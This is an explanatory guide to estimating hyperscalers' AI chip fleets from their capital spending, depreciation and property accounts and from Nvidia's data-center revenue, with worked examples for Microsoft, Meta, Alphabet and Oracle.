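# Estimating how many AI chips a company has in service from its capital spending and depreciation accounts

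## What do company accounts say about AI chips, and what do they leave out?

Outsiders estimate how many AI chips a company owns and runs mainly from its financial records. The largest data-center operators, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), publish audited figures for what they spend on equipment and how fast they write off its cost, but they rarely publish how many AI chips that equipment contains. Estimates therefore have to convert dollars into chips, and following them takes a little knowledge of hardware and accounting.

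### The chip and its unit of measure

An accelerator is a chip designed to do thousands of multiplications at once. This suits AI because training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has one called Trainium. Companies install these chips in groups. Server makers sell Nvidia's H100 GPU in machines that hold four or eight of them, and Google links up to 9,216 of its TPU7x chips into one "pod". Companies usually record the cost of a whole server in their accounts, including its memory, ordinary processors and casing.

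Chips of different generations differ so much in speed that a bare count is a poor guide to computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database from a research group that estimates who holds the world's accelerators, converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

In 8-bit arithmetic, each number takes up only eight binary digits, which makes calculations faster but less precise. For chips that cannot calculate in 8 bits, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed.

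Google's TPU7x, also called Ironwood and listed by Epoch AI as the TPUv7, shows how chips are converted to H100e. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* gives its peak speed as 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion for the H100, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a feature that skips multiplications by zero. Without it, according to a footnote, the speed is half as high. Epoch AI counts only "dense" operations, which don't use sparsity, so the ratio is 4,614 ÷ 1,979, or about 2.3, and one million TPU7x chips come to 2.3 million H100e. An analyst who missed the footnote would get a ratio of 1.2 and undercount Google's computing power by half. The choice of reference chip also matters, because the same datasheet covers a slower H100 on a plug-in card, which would give the TPU7x a ratio of 3.0.

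H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory, the links between chips, and how much of the peak a real program reaches. This matters little when comparing the TPU7x with the H100, because the TPU7x also moves data to and from its memory about 2.2 times as fast. It may matter more for other pairs of chips. The fleet with more chips can also have less computing power. For example, 300,000 TPU7x chips amount to about 700,000 H100e, more than a fleet of 600,000 H100s.

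### One chip through the accounts

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) explains depreciation using the example of a $40,000 chip. We can use the same chip, with invented dates, to introduce the other terms.

A company orders the chip in June 2025. Its property accounts do not change, though the notes to its accounts may include the order in total purchase commitments. When the chip arrives in October, the company adds $40,000 to its property and equipment. Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets in a period, and the cash-flow statement records it when the company pays. The $40,000 is therefore part of 2025 capex if the company pays in December, but part of 2026 capex if it pays in February, even though the chip arrived in 2025. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had received but not yet paid for $26.7 billion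 of property and equipment, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier.

If a chip arrives before its data hall has power, the company records it under "construction in progress" and charges no depreciation on it until it is ready for use. The name is a little misleading, because this heading can include finished chips still in their crates as well as half-built data halls.

On January 1, 2026 the chip goes into service and depreciation begins. The company first has to settle on a useful life, meaning the period over which it expects to use the chip. Under straight-line depreciation it then charges an equal share of the cost in each year of that life:

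yearly charge = (cost − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

If a company buys a chip for $40,000 and assumes a four-year life with no resale value, its depreciation charge is $10,000 a year. Assuming an eight-year life cuts the charge to $5,000, so the company reports a higher profit from the same chip. Investors disagree over whether the five- and six-year lives now common for servers are too long.

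Suppose the company runs the chip for five years and scraps it at the end of 2030. Gross property and equipment is the original cost of everything still on the books, and the net figure is that cost minus the depreciation charged so far.

| At December 31 | Gross | Year's charge, four-year life | Net, four-year life | Year's charge, eight-year life | Net, eight-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
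| 2025 (not yet in service) | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| 2026 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| 2027 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| 2028 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 2029 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| 2030, just before scrapping | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

When the company retires the chip, it removes the $40,000 cost and the accumulated depreciation from its books. The two cancel out if the chip was depreciated over a four-year life. With an eight-year life, $15,000 of the cost remains, and the company must report a loss unless it sells the used chip for at least that much.

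The gross column is more useful for counting chips because it stays at $40,000 for as long as the company keeps the chip. The net figure depends not only on the number of chips but also on their age and the useful life the company chose. A net value of $30,000 could represent a chip after one year of service on a four-year life, or after two years on an eight-year life. During 2030, a company using the four-year life has a working chip with a net value of zero and no depreciation charge, so the chip adds nothing to either figure.

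Even gross cost records the prices a company paid. Rajgopal points out that a chip bought at the peak of a shortage is recorded at a higher cost than an identical one bought a year later. The difference stays in the accounts even when prices later fall. Under US rules, a company writes equipment down early only if the cash it expects from using and then disposing of the equipment drops below book value. Companies usually apply this test to groups of assets, so one outdated chip rarely triggers a write-down.

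### What an annual report itemises

Microsoft's report for the year to June 2026 is a recent example of what an outsider has to work with. Its note on property and equipment contains these lines, in billions of dollars:

| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| Buildings and improvements | 137.9 | 182.7 |
| Leasehold improvements | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Servers, network equipment, and software | 132.8 | 215.9 |
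| Furniture and equipment | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Total, at cost (gross) | 298.6 | 431.8 |
| Accumulated depreciation | (93.7) | (118.7) |
| Total, net | 205.0 | 313.1 |

The fourth line includes accelerators along with storage, switches, cables, software, and ordinary servers for email and databases. It grew by $83 billion in a year. AI hardware probably accounts for much of that growth, but Microsoft does not break the line down or give a number of chips in the note.

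Microsoft's other figures are just as broad. It spent $115.9 billion in cash on property and equipment during the year, up from $64.6 billion, which covers land and buildings as well as servers. Depreciation on all property and equipment was $34.3 billion. Microsoft puts the useful life of servers and network equipment at "two to six years" but doesn't say where in that range its accelerators fall. The table also leaves out $27.8 billion that Microsoft was owed from what it describes as activities to facilitate the purchase of server components. Microsoft books that sum under other current assets.

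Microsoft also has no line for construction in progress, so the note doesn't show how much of the $431.8 billion is waiting to enter service. Meta does have one. edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026) reproduces a table from the company's filing that lists $50.5 billion of construction in progress at the end of 2025, more than a fifth of Meta's gross property and equipment of $233.7 billion. Servers and network assets made up another $98.0 billion. Meta also separately reports the depreciation on its servers and network assets ($13.4 billion in 2025) and the useful life it assumes for most of them (five and a half years). These figures make its accounts easier to work with than Microsoft's, although Meta does not divide construction in progress between buildings and servers.

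Google's parent, Alphabet, uses a third layout. It had $203.7 billion of "technical infrastructure" in service at the end of 2025, including data-center land and buildings, according to the copy of its table on edgar.tools (2026). Servers and network equipment make up approximately 60% of that, or about $122 billion, according to a footnote. Alphabet subtracts depreciation from its assets in service, then adds $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service. Comparing "server spending" across the three companies therefore means comparing a line that includes software, a line that does not, and a figure based on a rounded percentage. None of the three tables includes a chip count. Rajgopal says Meta has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have, which is one reason he chose it when he tried to reconstruct a company's fleet from public data.

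### Five different numbers of chips

A statement that a company "has" 100,000 AI chips may count chips ordered, delivered, owned, running, or available to one developer. In the following invented example, the largest of these counts is five times the smallest. A cloud company has ordered 100,000 chips, and its suppliers have delivered 80,000. A joint venture with outside investors owns 15,000 of those delivered, so the company itself owns 65,000. It has 50,000 of its own chips running and rents 20,000 of them to an AI developer that owns none.

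Orders are the hardest of these to find in company accounts. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $237.7 billion of non-cancelable commitments, but that total combines rented cloud capacity with servers, data centers and consumer gadgets.

Deliveries are easier to trace through chip sellers, which book revenue when they hand hardware to their immediate customer. Epoch AI takes most of its numbers from that revenue. But the immediate customer may be a firm that assembles servers. The finished server still has to reach the data center, where installation can take further weeks or months, so a chip can count as delivered well before it is running.

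The company that controls a chip may not fully own it. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company it judges to control them, without strict legal criteria, and warns readers not to treat its figures as a statement of any company's assets. Outside investors may own part of the hardware through a joint venture, as they do in some data centers of the AI developer xAI. Epoch AI expects the same of Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana. Meta owns 20% of the venture building the campus and records that stake as a $1.8 billion investment, separately from its property and equipment.

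The number of chips an AI developer can use may be far above or far below the number on its owner's books. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, so the chips behind ChatGPT are mostly on other companies' balance sheets. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, but that includes a share of OpenAI's own revenue, so it can't be converted directly into a number of rented chips. Google DeepMind, Google's research lab, shares the company's accelerators with products such as Search and with outside cloud customers, so Google's total overstates what the lab can use. Companies that own chips also rent them. Meta rents capacity from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents some from neoclouds, newer companies like CoreWeave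 that mainly rent out AI chips, and passes it on to its own customers.

### Who needs the estimate

Investors want chip counts to judge whether a company's depreciation is realistic and whether its spending earns a return, but Rajgopal complains that companies do not give them the data to test either. Epoch AI writes for researchers, policymakers and the public, who want to know which companies control the computing power behind AI. Chip counts also matter to people designing AI treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data-center operator shows that its verified work has used so much chip time that too little is left for a forbidden training run. In the version described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the inspector has to know how many chips the developer has, because uncounted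 chips could do undeclared work. A rougher version of this check is possible without a treaty. Suppose a company announces that it trained a model with 10^27 operations of 8-bit arithmetic in 90 days. An H100 that sustains 40% of its peak performs about 6 × 10^21 operations in that time, so the run needs roughly 160,000 H100e. If the company's accounts imply that it has only 50,000, it must have rented the rest or trained for nearly ten months, or else the announcement is wrong.

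## How is capital spending turned into a number of chips?

The most direct estimate starts with a company's capex for a year and strips out everything that isn't an accelerator:

chips bought = capex × share spent on computing equipment × share of that spent on accelerators ÷ full price per chip

The "full price" of a chip includes the chip itself, plus its share of the server around it and of the switches and cables that join servers together. The spending figure has to cover the same items. An analyst who divides a company's estimated spending on whole AI servers by the price of a bare chip will count too many chips.

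Meta's capex in 2025 was about $72 billion, according to Epoch AI. If 60% of it went on computing equipment, and 58% of that on accelerators with their servers and networking, then Meta spent about 35% of its capex, or $25.2 billion, on these systems. At $45,000 per chip, that would buy about 560,000 chips.

Meta reports only the $72 billion. The two shares and the price are illustrative. The estimate of 560,000 chips covers one year's purchases, so it excludes the chips Meta already had and may include some that were not yet installed in December. The count also doesn't measure computing power, which varies by chip generation. Epoch AI equates about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100's, with 250,000 H100e, so 560,000 Blackwells would amount to 1.4 million H100e. Capex alone isn't enough to determine which generation a company bought.

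### Which capex figure to use

Companies define capex differently, and one company can have two figures for the same year. Thurrott's *Microsoft Earnings Analysis* (2026) gives Microsoft's capex for the year to June 2026 as $145.3 billion. Microsoft paid $115.9 billion in cash for property and equipment that year. With the 35% share and $45,000 price from the Meta example, the larger figure gives about 1.1 million chips and the smaller one about 900,000.

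Reported capex differs from cash spending partly because of leases. Accounting rules treat some long rentals, called finance leases, much like purchases on credit, and treat others, called operating leases, more like ordinary rent. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion for the June quarter, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data-center sites. It paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment. An analyst counting chips can subtract the finance leases before applying an equipment share, since they are mainly for buildings.

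The rest of the difference between Microsoft's headline capex and its cash spending is timing, because capex counts equipment when the company receives it, not when it pays. In the September quarter of 2026, cash spending grew faster than capex. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company attributing this to the gap between receiving goods and paying for them, and to a smaller proportion of finance leases. The value of equipment received is the better measure for counting chips because it records hardware when it arrives.

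Some spending falls outside both measures for a while. Companies may record deposits to suppliers as other assets until the hardware arrives.

Meta's capex forecast of $135–145 billion for 2026 includes principal payments on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Meta therefore counts the lease principal it repays each year, whereas Microsoft counts the value of new leases. If each company took a 20-year finance lease on a $10 billion data hall, Microsoft's capex would rise by $10 billion at once, and Meta's would rise by an average of $0.5 billion a year over the lease.

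A company's reported capex can change without any change in what it builds. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centers and office buildings from 15 years to 25. Under US rules, a lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and many companies set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases, which it leaves out of capex. On the July call, chief financial officer Amy Hood lowered her capex forecast for calendar 2026 from roughly $190 billion to about $175 billion and said that investment expectations were otherwise unchanged. An analyst who missed the explanation and applied the same accelerator share to the lower figure would have wrongly cut the estimate of Microsoft's chip purchases by 8%.

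*Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the forecast had fallen to about $170 billion by October. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, though it had expected to spend more than $50 billion. Hood attributed the shortfall partly to late deliveries of third-party capacity. If that capacity consists mainly of leased data halls, the shortfall does not necessarily mean that Microsoft bought fewer chips.

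Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses financial filings to compare companies on the same basis, adding cash spending to new finance leases. By this measure, the five hyperscalers spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. The total still mixes chips with leased buildings and omits operating leases. Whichever definition of capital spending an analyst picks, the equipment share has to refer to the same one, because Microsoft's total is $145.3 billion under one definition and $115.9 billion under another.

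### How much goes on computing equipment

Microsoft gives the most regular guide to its equipment spending. Each quarter it splits capex between long-lived assets, such as land and buildings, and short-lived assets, which it describes as primarily CPUs and GPUs. CIO Dive reported the split for the September 2025 quarter, and Microsoft gave the June 2026 split on its July call. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about 75% of capex went on short-lived assets in the September 2026 quarter.

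| Quarter ending | Capex | Short-lived share | Short-lived spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $35 billion | about half | $17.5 billion |
| June 2026 | $41 billion | about two thirds | $27 billion |
| September 2026 | $45.2 billion | about three quarters | $34 billion |

Over the year, Microsoft's total capex grew by about 30%, but its spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled. An analyst who still assumed the 50% share from 2025 would have estimated that spending at $22.6 billion for the latest quarter, a third too low. Some of the spending replaces old servers, as CIO Dive notes. Replacements count as chips bought, but they don't enlarge the fleet by the same number.

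For Alphabet, the only guide is a rougher figure from a footnote in its annual report, which puts servers and network equipment at 60% of its assets in service. Alphabet's capex reached a record $51.4 billion in the September quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Sixty percent of that would be about $31 billion, but servers probably make up a larger share of Alphabet's purchases than of its assets in service, because they leave the books after several years while buildings stay for decades. The 60% also excludes assets not yet in service, many of which may be unfinished data centers.

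Forecasts are a weaker basis for a chip count than reported spending. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet would have to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its plan for the year, at least a fifth more than in its record quarter. A count based on the full-year plan would include hardware that Alphabet may not receive until 2027.

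Oracle spends relatively little of its own money on buildings. It told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex goes on revenue-generating equipment, because leases cover the land, buildings and power. Oracle doesn't start paying for those leases until the landlord hands over a finished data center. Its capex was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's, but it probably bought more than half as many Nvidia chips as Meta did. The capex of Microsoft, Meta and Oracle is in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, which would give Oracle about 6% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. Epoch AI raises that to 7–8% because Oracle spends less of its capex on buildings.

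Amazon requires the opposite correction. It has the highest capex of any hyperscaler, but a large minority of that goes to retail infrastructure such as warehouses, according to Epoch AI. Applying Oracle's equipment share to Amazon would count spending on warehouse equipment, such as conveyor belts, as spending on GPUs.

### How much of the equipment is accelerators

None of these splits separates accelerators from other computers. Microsoft's short-lived assets include CPUs and GPUs, and on the July call its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that CPUs are just as important as GPUs for running AI agents. If Microsoft is buying more ordinary servers to run agents, accelerators could be a shrinking share of its short-lived assets even as the total grows.

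Outsiders therefore estimate a company's chip purchases from the seller's revenue. Nvidia reports its data-center revenue, and analysts estimate how much of it comes from each large customer. Epoch AI used these estimates in two checks on Meta and Microsoft. It chose those companies because they rely mainly on Nvidia, whereas Google and Amazon also buy large numbers of chips they designed themselves.

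One check is a ratio:

Nvidia share of capex = (Nvidia's data-center revenue × customer's share of that revenue) ÷ customer's capex

Analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024 and Meta for about 11%. These shares imply that spending on Nvidia products grew rapidly as a fraction of each company's capex through 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, the fraction of Meta's capex spent on Nvidia products would have fallen. Epoch AI thought this unlikely because AI was presumably driving the rapid growth in Meta's capex. A revenue share of 13–14% made the fraction rise slightly, and Epoch AI settled on about 13%.

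Epoch AI describes a $10 billion order as about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, which implies a total of around $200 billion. The 11% assumption therefore gives $22 billion, or 31% of Meta's capex, about the level of the year before, while the 13% assumption gives $26 billion, or 36%.

This check can rule out extreme answers. If Meta had accounted for 30% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, it would have spent $60 billion of its $72 billion capex on Nvidia hardware, leaving only $12 billion for land, buildings, power equipment and all its other computers. But the check does little to help us choose between 11% and 13%. That choice depends on the assumption that Nvidia's share of Meta's capex kept growing. Meta was also building data centers on a large scale, and a surge in construction could have kept that share flat even as Meta bought far more chips.

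The ratio also uses the customer shares it is supposed to test. For its other check, Epoch AI started from each company's total capex and estimated how much of it went to Nvidia. On this estimate, Meta provided about 11% of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue and Microsoft about 18%. Epoch AI considers these results consistent with the analysts' estimates, but it calls the model a sketch and leaves a full version for later.

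| | Direct capex model | Share Epoch AI adopted | Difference at $200 billion of Nvidia revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 11% | about 13% | $4 billion |
| Microsoft | 18% | 21% | $6 billion |

The direct results are about 15% below the adopted shares for both companies. That is close for a method with so many assumptions, though two companies are a small sample. The $6 billion difference for Microsoft is still equivalent to about 130,000 chips at $45,000 each.

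These figures also allow a rough estimate of Nvidia's share of Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets, which Microsoft doesn't publish. Microsoft's capex in 2025 was about $110 billion. If half went on short-lived assets, as in the September quarter, that is $55 billion. Eighteen to 21% of Nvidia's revenue is $36–42 billion, so Nvidia hardware would have made up between two thirds and three quarters of the short-lived spending. The true share is probably a little lower, because short-lived assets rose to about two thirds of Microsoft's capex in the last quarter of the year.

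The same reasoning explains why more capex does not always mean more Nvidia chips. Google's capex was about $90 billion in 2025, $18 billion more than Meta's, yet Epoch AI estimates that Google bought less from Nvidia. Spending on TPUs could easily account for the gap. Google spent $12–13 billion on the TPU chips alone, and Epoch AI estimates that its total TPU-related capex was several times that.

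### What one chip costs to install

Epoch AI puts the full price of Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product that companies buy in racks of 72 GPUs, at less than $50,000 per GPU, including networking. For the neocloud CoreWeave, it uses "$30–40k+" per GPU. Google reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s in 2024 for approximately $15 billion, or about $37,500 each. These prices may not cover the same items, and the next section covers how analysts estimate them. Dividing the $25.2 billion in the Meta example by $30,000 instead of $45,000 gives 840,000 chips instead of 560,000.

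A price per chip can also be used to check news reports. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips, or $100,000 per chip, for Stargate Abilene, a data-center campus in Texas that serves OpenAI. Epoch AI points out that 400,000 GPUs should have cost about $20 billion, and that Oracle's overall capex was too small for it to have spent $40 billion on Nvidia equipment for one project. It suggests that the sum may include a later expansion of the site or equipment other than computers. Another possibility is that the report meant 400,000 GB200 modules, which hold two GPUs each. The price would then be $50,000 per GPU.

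Capital spending is more useful as an upper limit on chip purchases than as an estimate of them. A company whose capital spending totaled $35 billion in a year can't have added $40 billion of chips that year, unless someone else paid or the chips came under an operating lease.

### Which input causes most of the error

Changing one input at a time in the Meta example shows where the uncertainty comes from. All rows use capex of $72 billion.

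| Accelerator share of capex | Full price per chip | Chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $45,000 | 560,000 |
| 25% | $45,000 | 400,000 |
| 45% | $45,000 | 720,000 |
| 35% | $50,000 | 504,000 |
| 35% | $40,000 | 630,000 |
| 25% | $50,000 | 360,000 |
| 45% | $40,000 | 810,000 |

Varying the accelerator share between 25% and 45% changes the estimate by 320,000 chips, while varying the price between $40,000 and $50,000 changes it by 126,000. When both vary, the highest estimate is 2.25 times the lowest, and most of that spread comes from the share. A separate figure for AI server spending in Meta's accounts would therefore help more than better price data.

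Epoch AI's direct model and its adopted share put Meta's 2025 spending with Nvidia at $22–26 billion. At the $37,500 per GPU implied by Google's order, that buys 590,000 to 690,000 GPUs. The $50,000 rack price is less suitable because it probably includes parts that Nvidia doesn't supply, but dividing $22 billion by it gives a cautious low estimate of 440,000. These sourced inputs therefore give a range of 440,000 to 690,000 GPUs, which is a little over half as wide as the illustrative one.

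Price is now a larger source of error than spending, because the high price is a third above the low one, while the high spending figure is only 18% above the low one. The estimate is also uncertain because Google's order dates from 2024 and covers one product, while Meta probably bought a mixture of older and newer GPUs at different prices. The range also leaves out AMD accelerators and the hundreds of thousands of its own chips that Meta has deployed.

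### What higher memory prices do to the estimate

Price became harder to estimate in 2026 because memory grew more expensive. Every AI server contains a lot of it, both beside the accelerator and elsewhere in the machine. Microsoft said in July that higher component prices had added to its $41 billion of capex. In October, according to 陆, Hood again mentioned higher memory and storage costs as part of the company's short-lived spending. Microsoft did not give a dollar amount for them.

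When memory and storage cost more, the same budget buys fewer chips. Suppose, for illustration, that they account for $9,000 of a full price of $45,000 per chip, and their cost doubles. The full price rises to $54,000, and a budget of $25.2 billion pays for 467,000 chips instead of 560,000, a drop of 17%. In general, if memory and storage make up a fraction m of the old price and their cost rises by a fraction g, the number of chips per dollar falls to 1 ÷ (1 + m × g) of what it was.

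Meta forecasts capex of $135–145 billion for 2026. If 35% of that goes to accelerators, it would buy 1.05–1.13 million chips at the 2025 price of $45,000, or 875,000–940,000 at $54,000. If the 2026 price is $54,000, an analyst who used the 2025 price would overstate Meta's purchases by a fifth.

Higher memory prices can also distort the two shares. They make all computers more expensive, so computing equipment can take up a larger share of capex even if the company buys no more machines than before. The accelerators' share of that equipment could rise or fall, depending on whether AI servers or ordinary ones go up more in price. Short-lived assets grew from half to three quarters of Microsoft's capex, and some of that increase may therefore reflect higher prices rather than more hardware. Microsoft's short-lived spending rose by about 94% between the September quarters of 2025 and 2026. If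 the average price of the equipment rose by 20% over that time, Microsoft bought only about 60% more hardware.

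## How does Nvidia's revenue show who bought its chips?

Many published chip counts start from the seller's accounts. Outsiders turn Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue into a number of GPUs, then divide the GPUs among buyers:

GPUs sold = sum over chip types of (revenue from the type ÷ its average selling price)

one buyer's GPUs = GPUs sold × buyer's share of Nvidia's revenue × correction for bulk discounts

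The average selling price is the seller's revenue from a chip type divided by the units sold. Nvidia rarely gives unit totals or names customers, so analysts have to estimate most of these inputs. In an early estimate with data up to mid-2024, Epoch AI treated every GPU sold from 2023 onward as an H100 costing $20,000 to $40,000, and arrived at roughly 3 million H100 equivalents since the start of 2022. Epoch AI now prices each chip generation separately.

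### Removing what isn't a chip

Nvidia splits its data-center revenue into compute and networking. Networking covers the switches, cables and other parts that connect chips, so an estimate of chip numbers has to exclude it before dividing revenue by chip prices. Compute revenue still includes some software and rented cloud capacity, which brought in about $2 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $100 billion for compute as a whole. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95–99% of compute revenue.

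In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia had data-center revenue of $51.2 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, of which $43.0 billion was compute and $8.2 billion networking. Subtracting networking, and 2.5% of compute for software and cloud, leaves about $42 billion. Dividing the full $51.2 billion by chip prices would overcount GPUs by 22%.

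The networking share rose from 16% in that quarter to 20% in the quarter to April 2026, when compute brought in $60 billion and networking $15 billion, according to a call transcript published by Futu. An analyst who still used 16% for the later quarter would overcount chips by about 5%.

### Splitting the revenue by generation

Nvidia doesn't regularly break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI estimates the split from remarks on earnings calls. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-center revenue, and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. The B300, a version of the B200 with more memory, reached two thirds of Blackwell revenue by October 2025. Epoch AI groups some similar chips, such as the H200 with the H100, and ignores sales of the L40, a cheaper data-center GPU.

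Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, brought in about $2 billion in the October 2025 quarter, according to VectorShift. Sales of the H20, a weaker Hopper chip for the Chinese market, came to about $50 million. That leaves $39.9 billion for Blackwell. Two thirds of that, or $26.6 billion, came from the B300, and the other $13.3 billion came from the B200.

Mistakes in this split matter most when the chips differ greatly in price. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, $1 billion buys about 39,000 H100s or 88,000 H20s. Counting Chinese H20 sales as H100s would understate the number of chips and overstate their computing power.

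### How much Nvidia earns per chip

Epoch AI gives each chip a price range. Each midpoint below is the geometric mean of that range, which is the square root of the product of the low and high prices.

| Chip | Period | Price range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
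| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| B200 | from late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| B300 | from mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

The evidence is best for Hopper. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated the price of each GPU in an eight-GPU H100 server at about $24,000 in 2023 and $20,000–23,000 in September 2024, after price cuts.

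For the B200, Huang named a price of $30,000 to $40,000 in March 2024. Production costs point to a somewhat lower price. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. Gross margin is the fraction of the price left after that cost, so:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A 75% margin gives $25,600 and an 80% margin gives $32,000. Epoch AI puts less weight on this method because Nvidia publishes a margin for the whole company but not for the B200.

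Rack prices provide another estimate of Nvidia's revenue per GPU. Most Blackwells go into 72-GPU racks, the GB200 NVL72 or its successor, the GB300 NVL72. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million and the bank HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. But Nvidia books part of that as networking revenue, and when another firm assembles the rack, Nvidia isn't paid for parts it didn't make. Epoch AI therefore estimates compute revenue at $35,000–40,000 per GPU. In a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled", it widens this range to $33,000–42,000.

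Epoch AI estimates the B300's price by adding 10–20% to its price range for the B200. The B300 has roughly 100 gigabytes more memory, which at $15 per gigabyte adds $1,500 to the production cost and $6,000 to the price, if Nvidia earns its usual 75% margin. HSBC's estimate for a GB300 rack is also about 15% above its estimate for a GB200 rack. Apple reportedly paid more than Epoch AI's estimate, $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for complete racks, but it isn't a bulk buyer of AI hardware.

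All these prices exclude some of what a buyer pays, so they are lower than the full installed price of $45,000–50,000 per chip that an analyst would compare with capex.

### Server parts sold with the chips

Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so its compute revenue also includes sales of the other server parts. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server costs 38% more than its GPUs alone. If Nvidia sold every GPU this way, dividing its revenue by the price of the GPUs alone would overstate the number sold by up to 38%.

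The real error is probably much smaller, because most buyers get their servers from other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro. Nvidia's own H100 servers made up about 20% of its data-center revenue, according to a 2023 article. With a 38% premium, the extra parts would account for 20% × 0.38 ÷ 1.38, or 5.5% of revenue, and the overcount would be about 6%. Some of those parts count as networking, which reduces the error further. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for server parts instead of correcting for them separately. It also raised its H100 prices slightly.

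### Counting the chips in one quarter

Dividing the October 2025 revenue by the midpoint prices gives:

| Chip | Revenue | Price | GPUs sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 billion | $25,600 | 78,000 |
| H20 | $0.05 billion | $11,400 | 4,000 |
| B200 | $13.3 billion | $37,200 | 357,000 |
| B300 | $26.6 billion | $43,200 | 616,000 |
| Total | $42.0 billion | | 1,055,000 |

The total would be 1.2 million GPUs if every price were at the low end of its range, and 930,000 if every price were at the high end. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, the midpoint total is about 2.5 million H100e. The B300's share of Blackwell revenue affects the total less than the prices do. If that share were half instead of two thirds, the total would rise by only about 25,000 GPUs.

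### Comparing the model with Huang's totals

Huang also gave unit totals that outsiders can use to test the model. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two dies (pieces of silicon) in each Blackwell package as separate GPUs.

| Through October 2025, excluding China | Huang | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
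|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| H100e, at 2.5 per Blackwell | 11.5 million | 10.65 million | −7% |

The model's errors nearly cancel out in the number of chips. They don't in computing power, because the missing chips are the faster ones.

The close match for Hopper is partly circular, because Epoch AI raised its H100 price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion. At Huang's $25,000 per GPU, that would mean 5 million chips, a quarter more than he reported. His $100 billion figure may be heavily rounded. Server parts and L40 sales could also explain some of the difference, but the L40 is unlikely to account for most of it, since one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion of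 L40 sales for 2023.

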